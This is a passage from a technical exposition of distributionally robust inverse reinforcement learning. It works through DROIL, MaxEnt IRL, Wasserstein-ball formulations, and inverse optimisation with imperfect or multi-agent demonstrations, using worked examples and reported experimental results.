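The weights $w$ still need an outer loop, and the adversary must still match the recorded averages exactly. Bashiri and colleagues deal with both by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the objective. For any choice of $q$, the best weights then have a formula,

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\tilde\mu-\Phi\sum_t q_t\Big),$$

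and substituting it removes $w$ from the problem:

$$\max_q\ \Big\{\min_p \sum_t p_t^\top L\,q_t\ -\ \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|\tilde\mu-\Phi\sum_t q_t\Big\|^2\Big\}.$$

The adversary's averages may now differ from the recorded ones, with a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the penalty on any difference grows without limit, so the averages must again match exactly.

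The minimum over $p$ is an ordinary planning problem, so linear programming duality can replace it with a value function $V_t(s)$, the learner's lowest expected loss from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards. The whole game is then a single quadratic program, with a concave objective and linear constraints:

$$\max_{q,V}\ \sum_s I(s)V_0(s)-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|\tilde\mu-\Phi\sum_t q_t\Big\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_t(s)\le (Lq_t)(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V_{t+1}(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a,t,$$

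together with the flow constraints on $q$, and with $V$ equal to zero after the last step.

In the three-position example with distance loss, the learner loses 0.5 when the adversary matches the recorded mean of 1 and mean square of 1.5 exactly. With $\lambda=0.05$, the penalty lets the adversary move the mean to 0.9 and the mean square to 1.55. The adversary then visits the middle on 25% of trips instead of 50%, and the learner's loss rises to 0.75. The weights are still 2 and −1.

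By the formula for $w$, the gap between the adversary's average and the recorded average for each feature equals $\lambda$ times that feature's weight. The penalty therefore allows the largest gaps on the features that matter most to the inferred reward, however well the record measures them. The adversary's answer is the same as under a hard limit on the distance between its averages and the record, about 0.11 in this example. But the designer sets $\lambda$ and learns this distance only after solving the problem, so it is hard to match the distance to the expected sampling error.

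The slack also depends on how the designer writes the features. If she numbers the positions −1, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the adversary can only reduce its visits to the middle from 50% to 45% with the same $\lambda$, and the learner's loss is 0.55. The numbering makes no difference under exact matching.

The link between penalising a reward and relaxing a match is general. Ho and Ermon (2016) showed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a convex penalty on the reward function in MaxEnt IRL becomes a convex measure of mismatch between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. They also noted that matching the recorded visit counts exactly is impractical in a large environment, because a finite record covers few of the state-action pairs and the learner could never visit the others.

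### The demonstrator with the most entropy

The term $\min_p\sum_t p_t^\top Lq_t$ is the generalised entropy of the demonstrator $q$, the lowest loss that anyone could achieve against him. So the adversary looks for the demonstrator who is hardest to imitate, subject to the record. With logarithmic loss this choice gives MaxEnt IRL, and the proof by Bashiri and colleagues rests on an argument that Grünwald and Dawid set out:

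1. Let each player choose a distribution over whole trajectories. Consider distributions of the form $P^*(\tau)=\exp(\alpha_0+\alpha\cdot\phi(\tau))$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature total. Under mild conditions, one of them matches the recorded averages.
2. If the learner announces $P^*$, its expected log loss against any demonstrator in the moment set is $-\alpha_0-\alpha\cdot\tilde\mu$. Every such demonstrator has the same average features, so the adversary can't do better by choosing one over another.
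3. The adversary can also choose $P^*$ itself, and the best announcement against $P^*$ is $P^*$. Any other announcement therefore has a worst case at least as bad.

So $P^*$ is the robust choice. It also has the highest entropy in the set. The entropy of any other member is at most the loss from announcing $P^*$ against it, and step 2 showed that this loss is the same for every member, so it equals the entropy of $P^*$. The formula for $P^*$ is the MaxEnt IRL formula, with $\alpha$ as the reward weights.

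The proof lets both players choose any distribution over trajectories, which is valid only when each action has a single possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the argument has to use causal entropy.

In the three-position example with a recorded mean of 1, symmetry makes $\alpha$ zero, so $P^*$ gives each position a probability of one third. The log loss of $P^*$ is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, whatever the demonstrator does. Grünwald and Dawid solve the same example, with the positions numbered −1, 0 and 1, for two other losses. The mismatch loss is 1 whenever the learner's position is wrong. The Brier score sums the squared gaps between the announced probabilities and the outcome, counting the visited position as 1 and the others as 0. The table shows the probabilities the adversary chooses for positions 0, 1 and 2 under each loss.

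| Loss | Recorded mean 1 | Recorded mean 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.04, 0.17, 0.79 |
| Brier | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Mismatch | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Distance | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | Any demonstrator in the set |

Under logarithmic loss, the learner keeps some probability on position 0 even when the recorded mean is close to 2, because its loss would be infinite if the demonstrator went to a position it had given zero probability. The Brier and mismatch losses stay finite in that case. With distance loss and a mean of 1.75, the best learner goes to position 2 and loses 0.25 against every demonstrator in the set, so the adversary's choice doesn't affect the loss.

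With logarithmic loss, the two players reach the same distribution. With other losses their solutions may differ, and then only the learner's has the worst-case guarantee. This matters because Bashiri and colleagues allow a designer to use either player's solution as the finished policy. In the distance game, when both averages match exactly, the adversary splits its trips 25%, 50% and 25%. Against that adversary, a learner that copied the split would lose 0.75 on average, while one that always went to position 1 would lose 0.5.

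### Solving it by projected gradient

Bashiri and colleagues solve the penalised problem by improving the adversary's marginals a little at a time:

1. Start from some valid marginals $q$ and compute the recorded averages $\tilde\mu$.
2. Find the learner's best reply $p$ to the current $q$, which is a linear program.
3. Compute the direction in which changing $q$ raises the objective fastest. For each state and action, this is $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ plus the learner's expected loss when the demonstrator is there, with $w$ taken from the formula above.
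4. Move $q$ a short way in that direction. If the result breaks the flow constraints, replace it with the nearest marginals that satisfy them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $q$ stops changing.

The direction in step 3 is the same reward that the adversary plans for in double oracle. Double oracle must find an equilibrium before it can adjust $w$, but here $w$ changes automatically with every step.

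Step 4 is the difficult one, because a small change to one number can break the flow constraints at many time steps. Bashiri and colleagues put Lagrange multipliers on those constraints, which leaves a separate problem for each time step. Sorting that time step's $|S||A|$ numbers solves it exactly. Finding the multipliers still takes iteration, so each projection is itself a small optimisation.

"Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presents its method as avoiding the need to repeatedly solve an inner reinforcement learning problem. That description fits the single quadratic program better than the listed algorithm, which still solves a planning problem in step 2 of every pass. The algorithm's saving comes from replacing two loops with one.

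### How much time it saves

They timed the method against double oracle on randomly generated grid tasks, with distance as the loss and the same stopping tolerance for both. The table gives averages over eight repetitions.

| Size | DROIL (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 | 19 times |
| 432 | 1.8 | 42.1 | 23 times |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 | 24 times |
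| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 | 6 times |
| 3,500 | 496 | 2,020 | 4 times |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 | 6 times |

Both methods reached the same cost at sizes 128, 1,024 and 2,000, and costs within 1% of each other at the other sizes, so the speed-up does not come from stopping at a worse answer.

DROIL was faster than double oracle on every problem, but its lead shrank from about twentyfold on the three smallest to between fourfold and sixfold on the three largest. Between sizes 1,024 and 5,500, its running time grew about 147 times and double oracle's about 35 times. The timings support the claim that DROIL is several times faster. They don't show the benefit of its other advantage, a problem size that can't grow exponentially, because the exponential blow-up that motivated the method never appeared on these grids.

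The problems were also small. The paper labels them only by "size", which fits the number of states multiplied by the number of steps. A 4×4 grid over 8 steps gives 128, and a 14×14 grid over 28 steps gives 5,488. The size is unlikely to be the number of cells in a square grid, because 128 is not a square number. If this reading is right, the largest task had 196 states.

### Highway driving with noisy demonstrators

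The most realistic test was a simulated three-lane highway. The learner's car can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic, while every other car keeps a constant speed. The features are the distances to the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane, and the learner's speed and lane. Bashiri and colleagues compared DROIL with maximum margin planning, the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, and LEARCH, a relative of maximum margin planning that can learn non-linear rewards. They tested each method on the highway that supplied the demonstrations and on four new random ones.

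For every method, they computed the best deterministic policy for the learned reward, then measured how often its actions differed from the optimal policy's and how much true reward it gave up. These are better measures than the one in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because they compare the learner with what the demonstrator was aiming for rather than with what he did.

DROIL did well on both measures, on the old highway and the new ones. Maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm got worse with more demonstrations. Bashiri and colleagues explain that additional demonstrations make the demonstrator's lapses more apparent. The results appear only as charts, without numbers, so the size of DROIL's lead is hard to state exactly.

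It is not clear that the choice of loss contributed much to DROIL's result on the highway. On the grid, a loss suited to the task had beaten a random one, but on the highway DROIL did well even with a random loss. The weights that matched the record may explain most of that result.

The comparison omits MaxEnt IRL. That method would have been the natural baseline because it assumes the demonstrator follows a MaxEnt policy, which is how these demonstrations were generated.

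The demonstrations come from a MaxEnt policy, which also limits what the experiment can show about human error. The policy's mistakes are random, so its most common action is a good one in nearly every situation, and a longer record makes this clearer. But for the driver who always stops 0.8 seconds short of his intended gap, the most common action is the mistake. Bashiri and colleagues motivate DROIL with experts who violate the assumption of optimality, but their experiment covers only random violations.

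### Larger problems

DROIL needs a number for every state and action, a known transition table and a complete table of losses. Bashiri and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only discrete or low-dimensional problems, and leave a version with neural networks to future work.

Methods for plain occupancy matching already avoid enumerating every policy. Ho and Ermon pointed out that exact matching would impose as many constraints as there are state-action pairs, which a policy with a limited number of adjustable parameters cannot realistically satisfy. They replaced the constraints with a smooth penalty and trained a neural network policy against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The method far outperformed its competitors on simulated physical control tasks. Swamy and colleagues likewise turned their moment-matching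 games into three practical algorithms, but the demonstrator is fixed in both approaches.

More recent work with similar names mostly applies the worst case to something other than the demonstrator. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) guards against the learner's own drift and an uncertain environment, and tests its controller on a drone that must avoid unsafe regions. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the closest technical descendant. It reuses the acronym DROIL, but its adversary picks the dynamics.

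Agrawal and colleagues keep the occupancy measures and flow constraints, but count visits to triples of state, action and next state. The flow constraints then no longer include the transition probabilities, which their learner doesn't know. Duality turns the adversary's choice into a weight on each recorded transition, so the learner can train on weighted samples. The researchers report results on continuous control tasks.

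Reweighting recorded transitions would not reproduce the original game, in which the adversary picks the demonstrator. Weights can only make those transitions more or less common, but an adversary choosing from a moment set can also propose a demonstrator who makes transitions that were never recorded, as long as his average features satisfy the set's constraints. A neural version would have to simulate such demonstrators to search over them. It would replace the concave program with two networks training against each other, and would probably lose the guarantee of reaching the best solution. No such version has become established, so the exact method remains limited to problems small enough to write out as a table.

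## What changes when the set is a Wasserstein ball around the recorded behaviour?

With a moment set, the adversary can move any distance from the recorded decisions as long as the average features stay the same. A Wasserstein ball instead limits the average distance the adversary moves from those decisions to the radius $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the record in the three-position example splits the trips 25%, 50% and 25%, and the radius is 0.1. The adversary can then move 10% of the trips by one position. If the learner is at position 1, the adversary does best by moving trips from the middle to the ends, which raises the learner's loss from 0.5 to 0.6. A learner at either end would have a loss of 1.1. The middle is therefore the best position, whereas all three positions tied at 1 with the moment set.

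The ball also tolerates sampling error better. When 100 trips from this demonstrator happened to split 20, 60 and 20, exact matching of both averages excluded him from the set. Moving 5% of trips from the middle to each end turns this record into his actual behaviour, so the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1, and a ball of radius 0.1 contains him.

### Which deviations count as small

The formal definition lets the designer choose both a ground metric $d$ and an order $p\ge 1$:

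$$W_p(Q,\hat P)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\tau')\sim\pi}\big[d(\tau,\tau')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\hat P$ gives equal weight to each of the $N$ recorded trajectories. The minimum is over all plans $\pi$ that pair trajectories from $Q$ with recorded ones.

The order $p$ of the Wasserstein distance determines how heavily it weights rare, large lapses. Suppose every recorded trip has a gap of 2.0 seconds to the car in front. One driver keeps 1.9 seconds on every trip, and another keeps 2.0 seconds on nine trips out of ten and 1.0 second on the tenth. With $p=1$, both are 0.1 away from the record. With $p=2$, the steady driver is still 0.1 away but the erratic one is about 0.32 away. An order of $p=1$ therefore suits a designer who worries about occasional lapses, because a ball of radius 0.1 includes the erratic driver when $p=1$ but not when $p=2$.

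The ground metric matters more. For whole trajectories, a designer could add up the differences in position at each step, or compare the two trajectories' feature totals. The cars' positions in a near miss and a collision might differ by only 10 centimetres. The two trips are then almost identical under the position metric, so the adversary can turn near misses into collisions using very little of the ball's radius. They may be far apart under the feature metric, because only one includes a collision. The position metric suits a designer who doubts the sensors, since a 10-centimetre sensor error could make one trip look like the other. It is a poor choice for a designer who trusts the sensors but has few recorded trips.

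Units cause a similar problem. A metric that adds seconds of following distance to metres of lane position needs a conversion factor between them, and that factor determines whether the adversary shifts the recorded behaviour towards tailgating or towards drifting out of lane.

### Replacing the worst case with a price

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so the learner can't check them one by one. Kantorovich duality, named after the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, turns the search into a much smaller problem. Instead of a fixed budget for moving trajectories, the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit of distance. For order 1 and under mild conditions,

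$$\max_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta,\tau)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\tau}\big[\ell(\theta,\tau)-\lambda\,d(\tau,\tau_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum treats each recorded trajectory $\tau_i$ separately, moving it only if that raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move. The optimal penalty per unit of distance is the one at which the adversary uses exactly the total movement the ball allows, or zero if the ball allows more than the adversary can use.

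In the three-position example, the trips at the ends already have the largest possible loss, 1, so moving them gains nothing. Moving a trip from the middle to an end raises its loss by 1 and costs $\lambda$. With a radius of 0.1, the expression is

$$0.1\lambda+0.5+0.5\max(0,\,1-\lambda).$$

Its minimum is 0.6, at $\lambda=1$, which matches the direct calculation. The minimizing $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the worst case rises as the radius grows. Once the radius passes 0.5, every trip is already at an endpoint, so increasing the radius further doesn't raise the worst case, and the minimizing $\lambda$ falls to zero.

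The penalty per unit of distance must also be high enough to stop the adversary from gaining without limit by moving trajectories further away. If the loss grows by 3 for every unit of distance, however far the trajectory moves, any penalty below 3 makes the worst-case penalized loss infinite.

### Linear rewards turn the ball into a norm penalty

In a deterministic world, MaxEnt IRL with a linear reward gives each trajectory the probability $e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}/Z(w)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature total and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the record, $\log Z(w)-w\cdot\tilde\mu$, where $\tilde\mu$ is the recorded feature average. A robust version minimises the worst average over a ball. Let the ground metric be the distance between feature totals, $\|\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\|$. The worst case then has a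 simple form:

1. The term $\log Z(w)$ is the same for every demonstrator, so the adversary can only try to lower the average of $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$.
2. Moving a trajectory's features by a distance $r$ lowers $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ by at most $r\|w\|_*$. The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot v$ over all vectors $v$ of length at most one.
3. The average move is at most $\varepsilon$, so the loss rises by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.
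4. If features can take any value, the adversary reaches this limit by shifting every trajectory by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction.

The robust learner therefore solves

$$\min_w\ \log Z(w)-w\cdot\tilde\mu+\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

This is ordinary MaxEnt IRL with a penalty on the size of the weights. Engineers often add such a penalty to prevent overfitting and choose its strength by trial and error. Here its strength is a distance between demonstrators, so a designer can reason about how large it should be.

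Suppose position is the only feature in the three-position example, and the recorded mean position is 1.2. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL gives position a weight of about 0.30. With a radius of 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.15. With a radius of 0.2 or more, it is exactly zero, because the learner can't distinguish the recorded behaviour from that of a demonstrator with no preference.

The penalised problem is also an entropy problem. The penalty equals the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all shifts $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$. Substituting this and exchanging the minimum and maximum gives

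$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \min_w\ \log Z(w)-w\cdot(\tilde\mu-\delta)\;=\;\max_P\big\{H(P):\ \|\mu(P)-\tilde\mu\|\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

For a fixed shift, the inner problem is MaxEnt IRL with slightly different recorded averages, and its value is the highest entropy $H$ that those averages allow. The outer maximum is attained at the shift that allows the most entropy. So the robust learner finds the most random behaviour whose feature averages lie within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded ones. In the example, the mean can be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3, and the most random behaviour has a mean of 1.1.

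A Wasserstein ball and a moment set with tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore produce the same learner in this case, even though the sets are different. A demonstrator who splits trips evenly between the two ends has the same mean as one who splits them 25%, 50% and 25%, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.5. The log-likelihood is the same for both because it depends only on feature averages. The distance loss differs between them, which is why the two sets gave worst cases of 0.6 and 1 earlier. The link to moment matching therefore depends on the loss as much as on the set.

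The ground metric determines the kind of penalty. If the distance between two trajectories is the largest gap in any one feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and training tends to set some weights to exactly zero. Euclidean distance gives a Euclidean penalty, which shrinks all the weights together. DROIL squares the Euclidean norm, so its designer can't set the tolerance on the feature averages in advance, as she could with the unsquared norm.

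When the features can take only certain values, the penalty is an upper bound on the damage the adversary can do, and it can be loose. Suppose the features are the position and its square, with weights of 2 and −1, so the rewards for the three positions are 0, 1 and 0. The dual norm of the weights is $\sqrt5$, about 2.24, so a radius of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.22. But the adversary's best option is to move trips from the middle to position 0, which lowers the reward by 1 for each moved trip and covers a distance of $\sqrt2$ in feature space. This lowers the average reward by only 0.07, about a third of the penalty.

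When outcomes are random, a trajectory's log-likelihood includes terms for good or bad luck. These terms average to zero for any demonstrator whose trajectories follow the real transition probabilities. The penalty remains a valid upper bound if the designer restricts the adversary to such demonstrators. The designer can also put a Wasserstein ball around the transition probabilities, which lets the adversary control the environment.

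### Inferring a cost from single decisions

Researchers developed much of the theory of Wasserstein balls for inverse optimisation, which is like IRL without the passage of time. A demonstrator sees a situation and makes one decision that minimises some cost, and the learner infers the cost from many recorded pairs of situations and decisions. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) puts a Wasserstein ball around these pairs.

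They also proposed a new loss, because the obvious one is hard to minimise. Suppose a driver can take a free road in 30 minutes, a road with a £4 toll in 20 minutes, or one with a £10 toll in 15 minutes, and he takes the free road. The learner has to estimate how many pounds a minute is worth to him. Counting his time, the free road is cheapest if a minute is worth less than £0.40, the £4 road if it is worth between £0.40 and £1.20, and the £10 road above that. The obvious loss is the squared distance between the predicted decision and the actual one, which they call the predictability loss. It is zero up to £0.40, jumps, and then stays flat until £1.20, so an algorithm has no slope to follow. Minimising it is NP-hard even when the cost is linear.

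The suboptimality loss measures how far the cost of the demonstrator's choice exceeds the lowest available cost, under the candidate cost function. If a minute is worth £0.50, the free road he took costs £15 in time and the £4 road costs £14 including time, so the loss is £1. This loss rises steadily with the value of a minute, and it is convex in the unknown parameters whenever the cost is linear in them. If the cost is convex and curves upward by at least a fixed amount, the suboptimality loss is also an upper bound on the predictability loss, up to a constant factor, so a guarantee on the suboptimality loss carries over to the predictability loss.

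A cost function that is zero everywhere would make every decision optimal, which is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell identified in IRL. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues exclude it by requiring, for example, that the largest absolute value among the weights be 1. This splits the search into two convex problems per weight, one for each sign.

### Three kinds of imperfect information

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues name three reasons why no candidate cost may fit the record exactly:

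- **Model uncertainty:** none of the learner's candidate costs expresses the demonstrator's real preferences.
- **Measurement noise:** the recorded situations or decisions contain errors.
- **Bounded rationality:** the demonstrator settles for a decision that is good enough, or carries out the best decision imperfectly.

Noise and bounded rationality can look identical in the data, but they call for different predictions. The learner should filter out noise to predict the demonstrator's real decision. But if the demonstrator settles for less than the best, the researchers want the learner to predict the imperfect choice he will actually make.

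They therefore propose a second loss for bounded rationality, which ignores the first $\delta$ of excess cost. If $\delta$ is £1, the driver who takes the free road when a minute is worth £0.50 has a loss of zero. The constant $\delta$ limits how costly the demonstrator's mistakes can be but does not indicate their direction.

If the Wasserstein ball contains the distribution of noise-free decisions, the optimal value of the robust problem is an upper bound on the learner's loss on new decisions. For this to hold at the chosen level of confidence, the radius must be large enough to cover both the sampling error and a known upper limit on how far noise can move the data.

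### Which cases a computer can solve

The difficulty of the problem depends on the inner maximum in the dual formula. When the candidate cost is linear in the decision and its weights don't depend on the situation, the suboptimality loss is concave in the situation and decision together. The adversary's problem for each recorded pair is then easy to solve, because any local maximum is also a global one. Applying duality again to each of these problems gives a single convex program for the whole task, whose constraints include dual norms like the one in the MaxEnt penalty. The result also holds when the learner minimises the average of the worst few per cent of losses instead of the overall average.

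The same theory gives the worst-case distribution for any candidate cost. The adversary can achieve the worst case by moving each recorded pair to at most two new points, so a designer can list the damaging decisions and judge whether they are plausible.

Quadratic costs are much harder. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that evaluating the worst case is NP-hard even for one candidate cost and one recorded decision. The adversary maximises a function that curves upward, so its best choice may be at any corner of the set of allowed decisions, and a box in 50 dimensions has about $10^{15}$ corners. The problem is also NP-hard for a linear cost whose weights depend on the situation. For quadratic costs they solve a convex approximation that never understates the worst case, with a test that can confirm afterwards that the answer was exact. In their experiments the answer was often exact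 when the radius was not too large.

For costs built from convex features, the ball can be moved into feature space, as in the MaxEnt derivation. If the features never increase distances, every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded decisions is also within $\varepsilon$ in feature space. The feature-space ball also includes combinations of feature values that no decision could produce, so it gives an upper bound on the worst case.

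### How much the ball helped in simulations

The simulations with linear costs used 10 recorded decisions, each a random choice that could cost up to 1 more than the best one. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues chose the radius by cross-validation from eight candidates and tested the learner on new, optimal decisions. The main competing method minimised the same loss with a radius of zero, so the difference between the two results is due to the ball. The simulations covered 25 combinations of problem size, with 10 to 50 decision variables and 10 to 50 situation variables.

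The ball reduced the suboptimality loss in all 25 cases, by between 12% and 28%. The improvement in predicting the decisions was smaller, below 10% in every case, and with 40 or more decision variables the two methods' reported scores were identical. A third method, which minimised the predictability loss directly, found no solution when given more than 10 recorded decisions, even with only 10 variables.

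They then treated the same imperfect decisions as the result of bounded rationality. The learner was given $\delta$, used the modified loss, and had to predict new imperfect decisions. This learner had the lowest suboptimality loss at every size, but the competitor predicted the decisions slightly better in almost every case.

For quadratic costs, they simulated a shopper who chooses how much of each of 10 products to buy, and recorded 20 purchases. The table compares the learner's losses on new decisions with and without a Wasserstein ball, and lower is better.

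| Problem with the record | Suboptimality, radius zero | Suboptimality, with ball | Predictability, radius zero | Predictability, with ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect but allowed decisions | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Noise that makes some decisions impossible | Unbounded | 0.040 | Unbounded | 0.24 |
| True cost outside the learner's candidates | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The ball made the biggest difference when noise produced impossible decisions, such as a negative amount of a product. Without a ball, the method fails in these cases because no distribution of possible decisions matches the record exactly. The best radius was usually the smallest one for which the ball contained any such distribution. When the true cost was outside the learner's candidates, the ball reduced suboptimality by only 3%, because allowing for different data helps little when every candidate is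 wrong.

### Demonstrators with several aims

People often weigh the same aims differently. Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, infer the aims from many people's decisions without knowing how much weight each person gave to each aim. For example, a learner might use investors' portfolios to infer the returns their analyst expects from each share, even though some investors care more about risk than others.

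A decision is Pareto optimal if no allowed alternative improves one aim without worsening another. Dong and Zeng's loss is the squared distance from a recorded decision to the nearest Pareto optimal one. To compute it, they choose several weightings of the aims (six in their experiments), find the best decision for each, and measure the distance to the nearest. This loss is a version of the predictability loss that Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues avoided, and it is not convex.

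Dong and Zeng treat bounded rationality as noise. In their model, a recorded decision may differ from a Pareto optimal one because of measurement error or because the person chose badly, and a single unknown distribution covers both. Their experiments simulate these differences by adding random errors that average zero or by rounding, so no simulated person errs consistently in one direction.

The loss is too irregular for the second round of duality that produced a convex program for linear costs. Dong and Zeng use the dual formula to write the problem as

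$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,v}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(\theta,y)-\lambda\|y-y_i\|\le v_i\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every possible decision } y.$$

This is a semi-infinite program, meaning that it has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints. The formula requires the possible decisions to be bounded. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so with unlimited room the adversary would profit from moving a decision far enough away at any price. They solve it with cutting planes:

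1. Start with no constraints except simple bounds on the unknowns.
2. Solve the problem with the current list of constraints.
3. For each recorded decision $y_i$, find the possible decision $y$ that violates its constraint most.
4. If no violation exceeds a chosen tolerance $\delta$, stop. Otherwise, add the violated constraints to the list and go back to step 2.

This resembles the double oracle algorithm, except that only the adversary's list of options grows, since the learner can choose any parameters in every round. Step 2 takes a lot of computation because it has to choose the nearest Pareto optimal decision for each constraint. With 20 recorded decisions and six weightings, one round can add 120 yes-or-no variables. Dong and Zeng point out that adding only the most violated constraint is enough.

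### What the theory promises for several aims

The algorithm is certain to stop. Each new constraint rules out the previous solution and everything close to it, so the solutions are at least a fixed distance apart, and only so many of them fit in a bounded space. The resulting limit on the number of rounds is exponential in the number of parameters plus the number of recorded decisions, so more data raises it. In the paper's portfolio experiment, the algorithm stopped after eight rounds.

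Dong and Zeng also bound the excess risk, the gap between the worst-case loss of the learned parameters and the lowest possible worst-case loss. Both worst cases are over a ball around the distribution of people's actual decisions. With high probability, the excess risk is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, the same rate as in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

The constant in the bound is large. In the first experiment, even with the tightest limits on the size of the decisions, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless there are more than 8,000 recorded decisions, but the portfolio experiment had only 20. The proof also appears to contain a small mistake. An earlier step shows that the learning problem gets harder as the aims become more sensitive to the parameters, but the final constant shrinks as that sensitivity grows. This doesn't affect the $1/\sqrt N$ rate.

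Dong and Zeng's first experiment had two aims and two decision variables, with random errors of up to 0.25 added to each variable. Using the Wasserstein ball reduced prediction error, especially with few recorded decisions. However, they tried five radii and reported the one with the lowest prediction error, which a user without test data couldn't do. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues' cross-validation is a fairer test.

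The portfolio experiment combined real returns for eight shares with simulated investors. Dong and Zeng computed 20 optimal portfolios and rounded each proportion to the nearest thousandth. The learner that used the Wasserstein ball estimated the best available combinations of risk and return more accurately than the learner without it. Rounding changes each proportion by at most 0.0005, so this experiment is a weak test of robustness to noise.

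### Agents who share a limited resource

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, infer a separate utility function for each of several agents who share a limited resource. Their examples include power generators that must jointly meet demand and mobile-phone base stations that share radio spectrum. In each round $t$, a vector of prices $\alpha_t$ determines how much of the resource each kind of action uses, and the agents' actions $\beta_t^i$ must satisfy $\alpha_t\cdot\sum_i\beta_t^i\le 1$. The agents coordinate if their actions maximise a weighted sum of their utilities under this shared limit.

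The test for coordination comes from the economic theory of revealed preference. Suppose tea costs £1 and coffee £0.50 one week, and the prices swap the next. A shopper with £1 a week buys one tea in the first week and one coffee in the second. In the first week he could have afforded the coffee and had money left over, so he seems to prefer tea. By the same argument, the second week shows that he prefers coffee. No utility function that increases with consumption explains both choices.

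The economist Sydney Afriat turned this reasoning into a set of linear inequalities, which Snow and Krishnamurthy extend to several agents. The record is consistent with coordination if and only if there are numbers $u_t^i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t^i$ such that, for every agent $i$ and every pair of rounds $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s^i-u_t^i\ \le\ \lambda_t^i\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s^i-\beta_t^i).$$

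Here $u_t^i$ is the agent's utility in round $t$, and $\lambda_t^i$ is how much the agent values a little more of the resource. Under the inequality, an action can be better than the one the agent chose in round $t$ only if it would have cost more at that round's prices. For the shopper, adding the inequalities for the two weeks gives $0.5(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\le 0$, which is impossible because $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both positive.

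A linear program can check whether these inequalities have a solution. If they do, a formula converts the solution into a concave utility function for each agent. The inequalities link the agents only through the shared prices, so agents who never communicate also pass if each chooses sensibly at those prices. "Coordination" here means an efficient outcome, however the agents reach it.

Noisy records usually fail the test, so the method adds $\lambda_t^i r$ to the right-hand side and finds the smallest $r$ that makes the inequalities solvable. The slack $r$ is measured in units of the shared budget, so the shopper's slack of 0.5 is half his weekly money. The robust version minimises the worst expected slack over a Wasserstein ball around a nominal distribution that puts all its weight on the single recorded dataset.

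Snow and Krishnamurthy provide a separate statistical test for coordination. It simulates how much slack noise alone could create and rejects coordination only when the observed slack is larger than noise would likely produce. This keeps the probability of wrongly rejecting coordination below a chosen level, but the user must know the noise distribution.

### A lower worst-case error, and where it may come from

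The numerical comparison comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, which simulated three agents over five rounds. It measured error as the largest gap between the Pareto optimal decisions implied by the true utilities and those implied by the inferred ones. Over 100 simulations, the robust method had a slightly higher average error than the ordinary one, 0.0687 against 0.0627, but about half the worst-case error, 0.4624 against 0.9012. Accepting a 10% higher average error to halve the worst case would be a good trade for many users. However, the paper describes both the average and worst-case errors as averages over the simulations, so it is unclear what the worst case covers.

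The method was also fast, needing fewer than 10 cutting-plane iterations on average. The theoretical limit on the number of iterations is on the order of $(1/\delta+1)^{2TM+2}$ for $M$ agents, $T$ rounds of data and a tolerance of $\delta$. For the paper's own example, with a tolerance of 0.1, this is $11^{32}$, or about $10^{33}$. The limit shows that the algorithm will stop, but is far too loose to predict the number of iterations.

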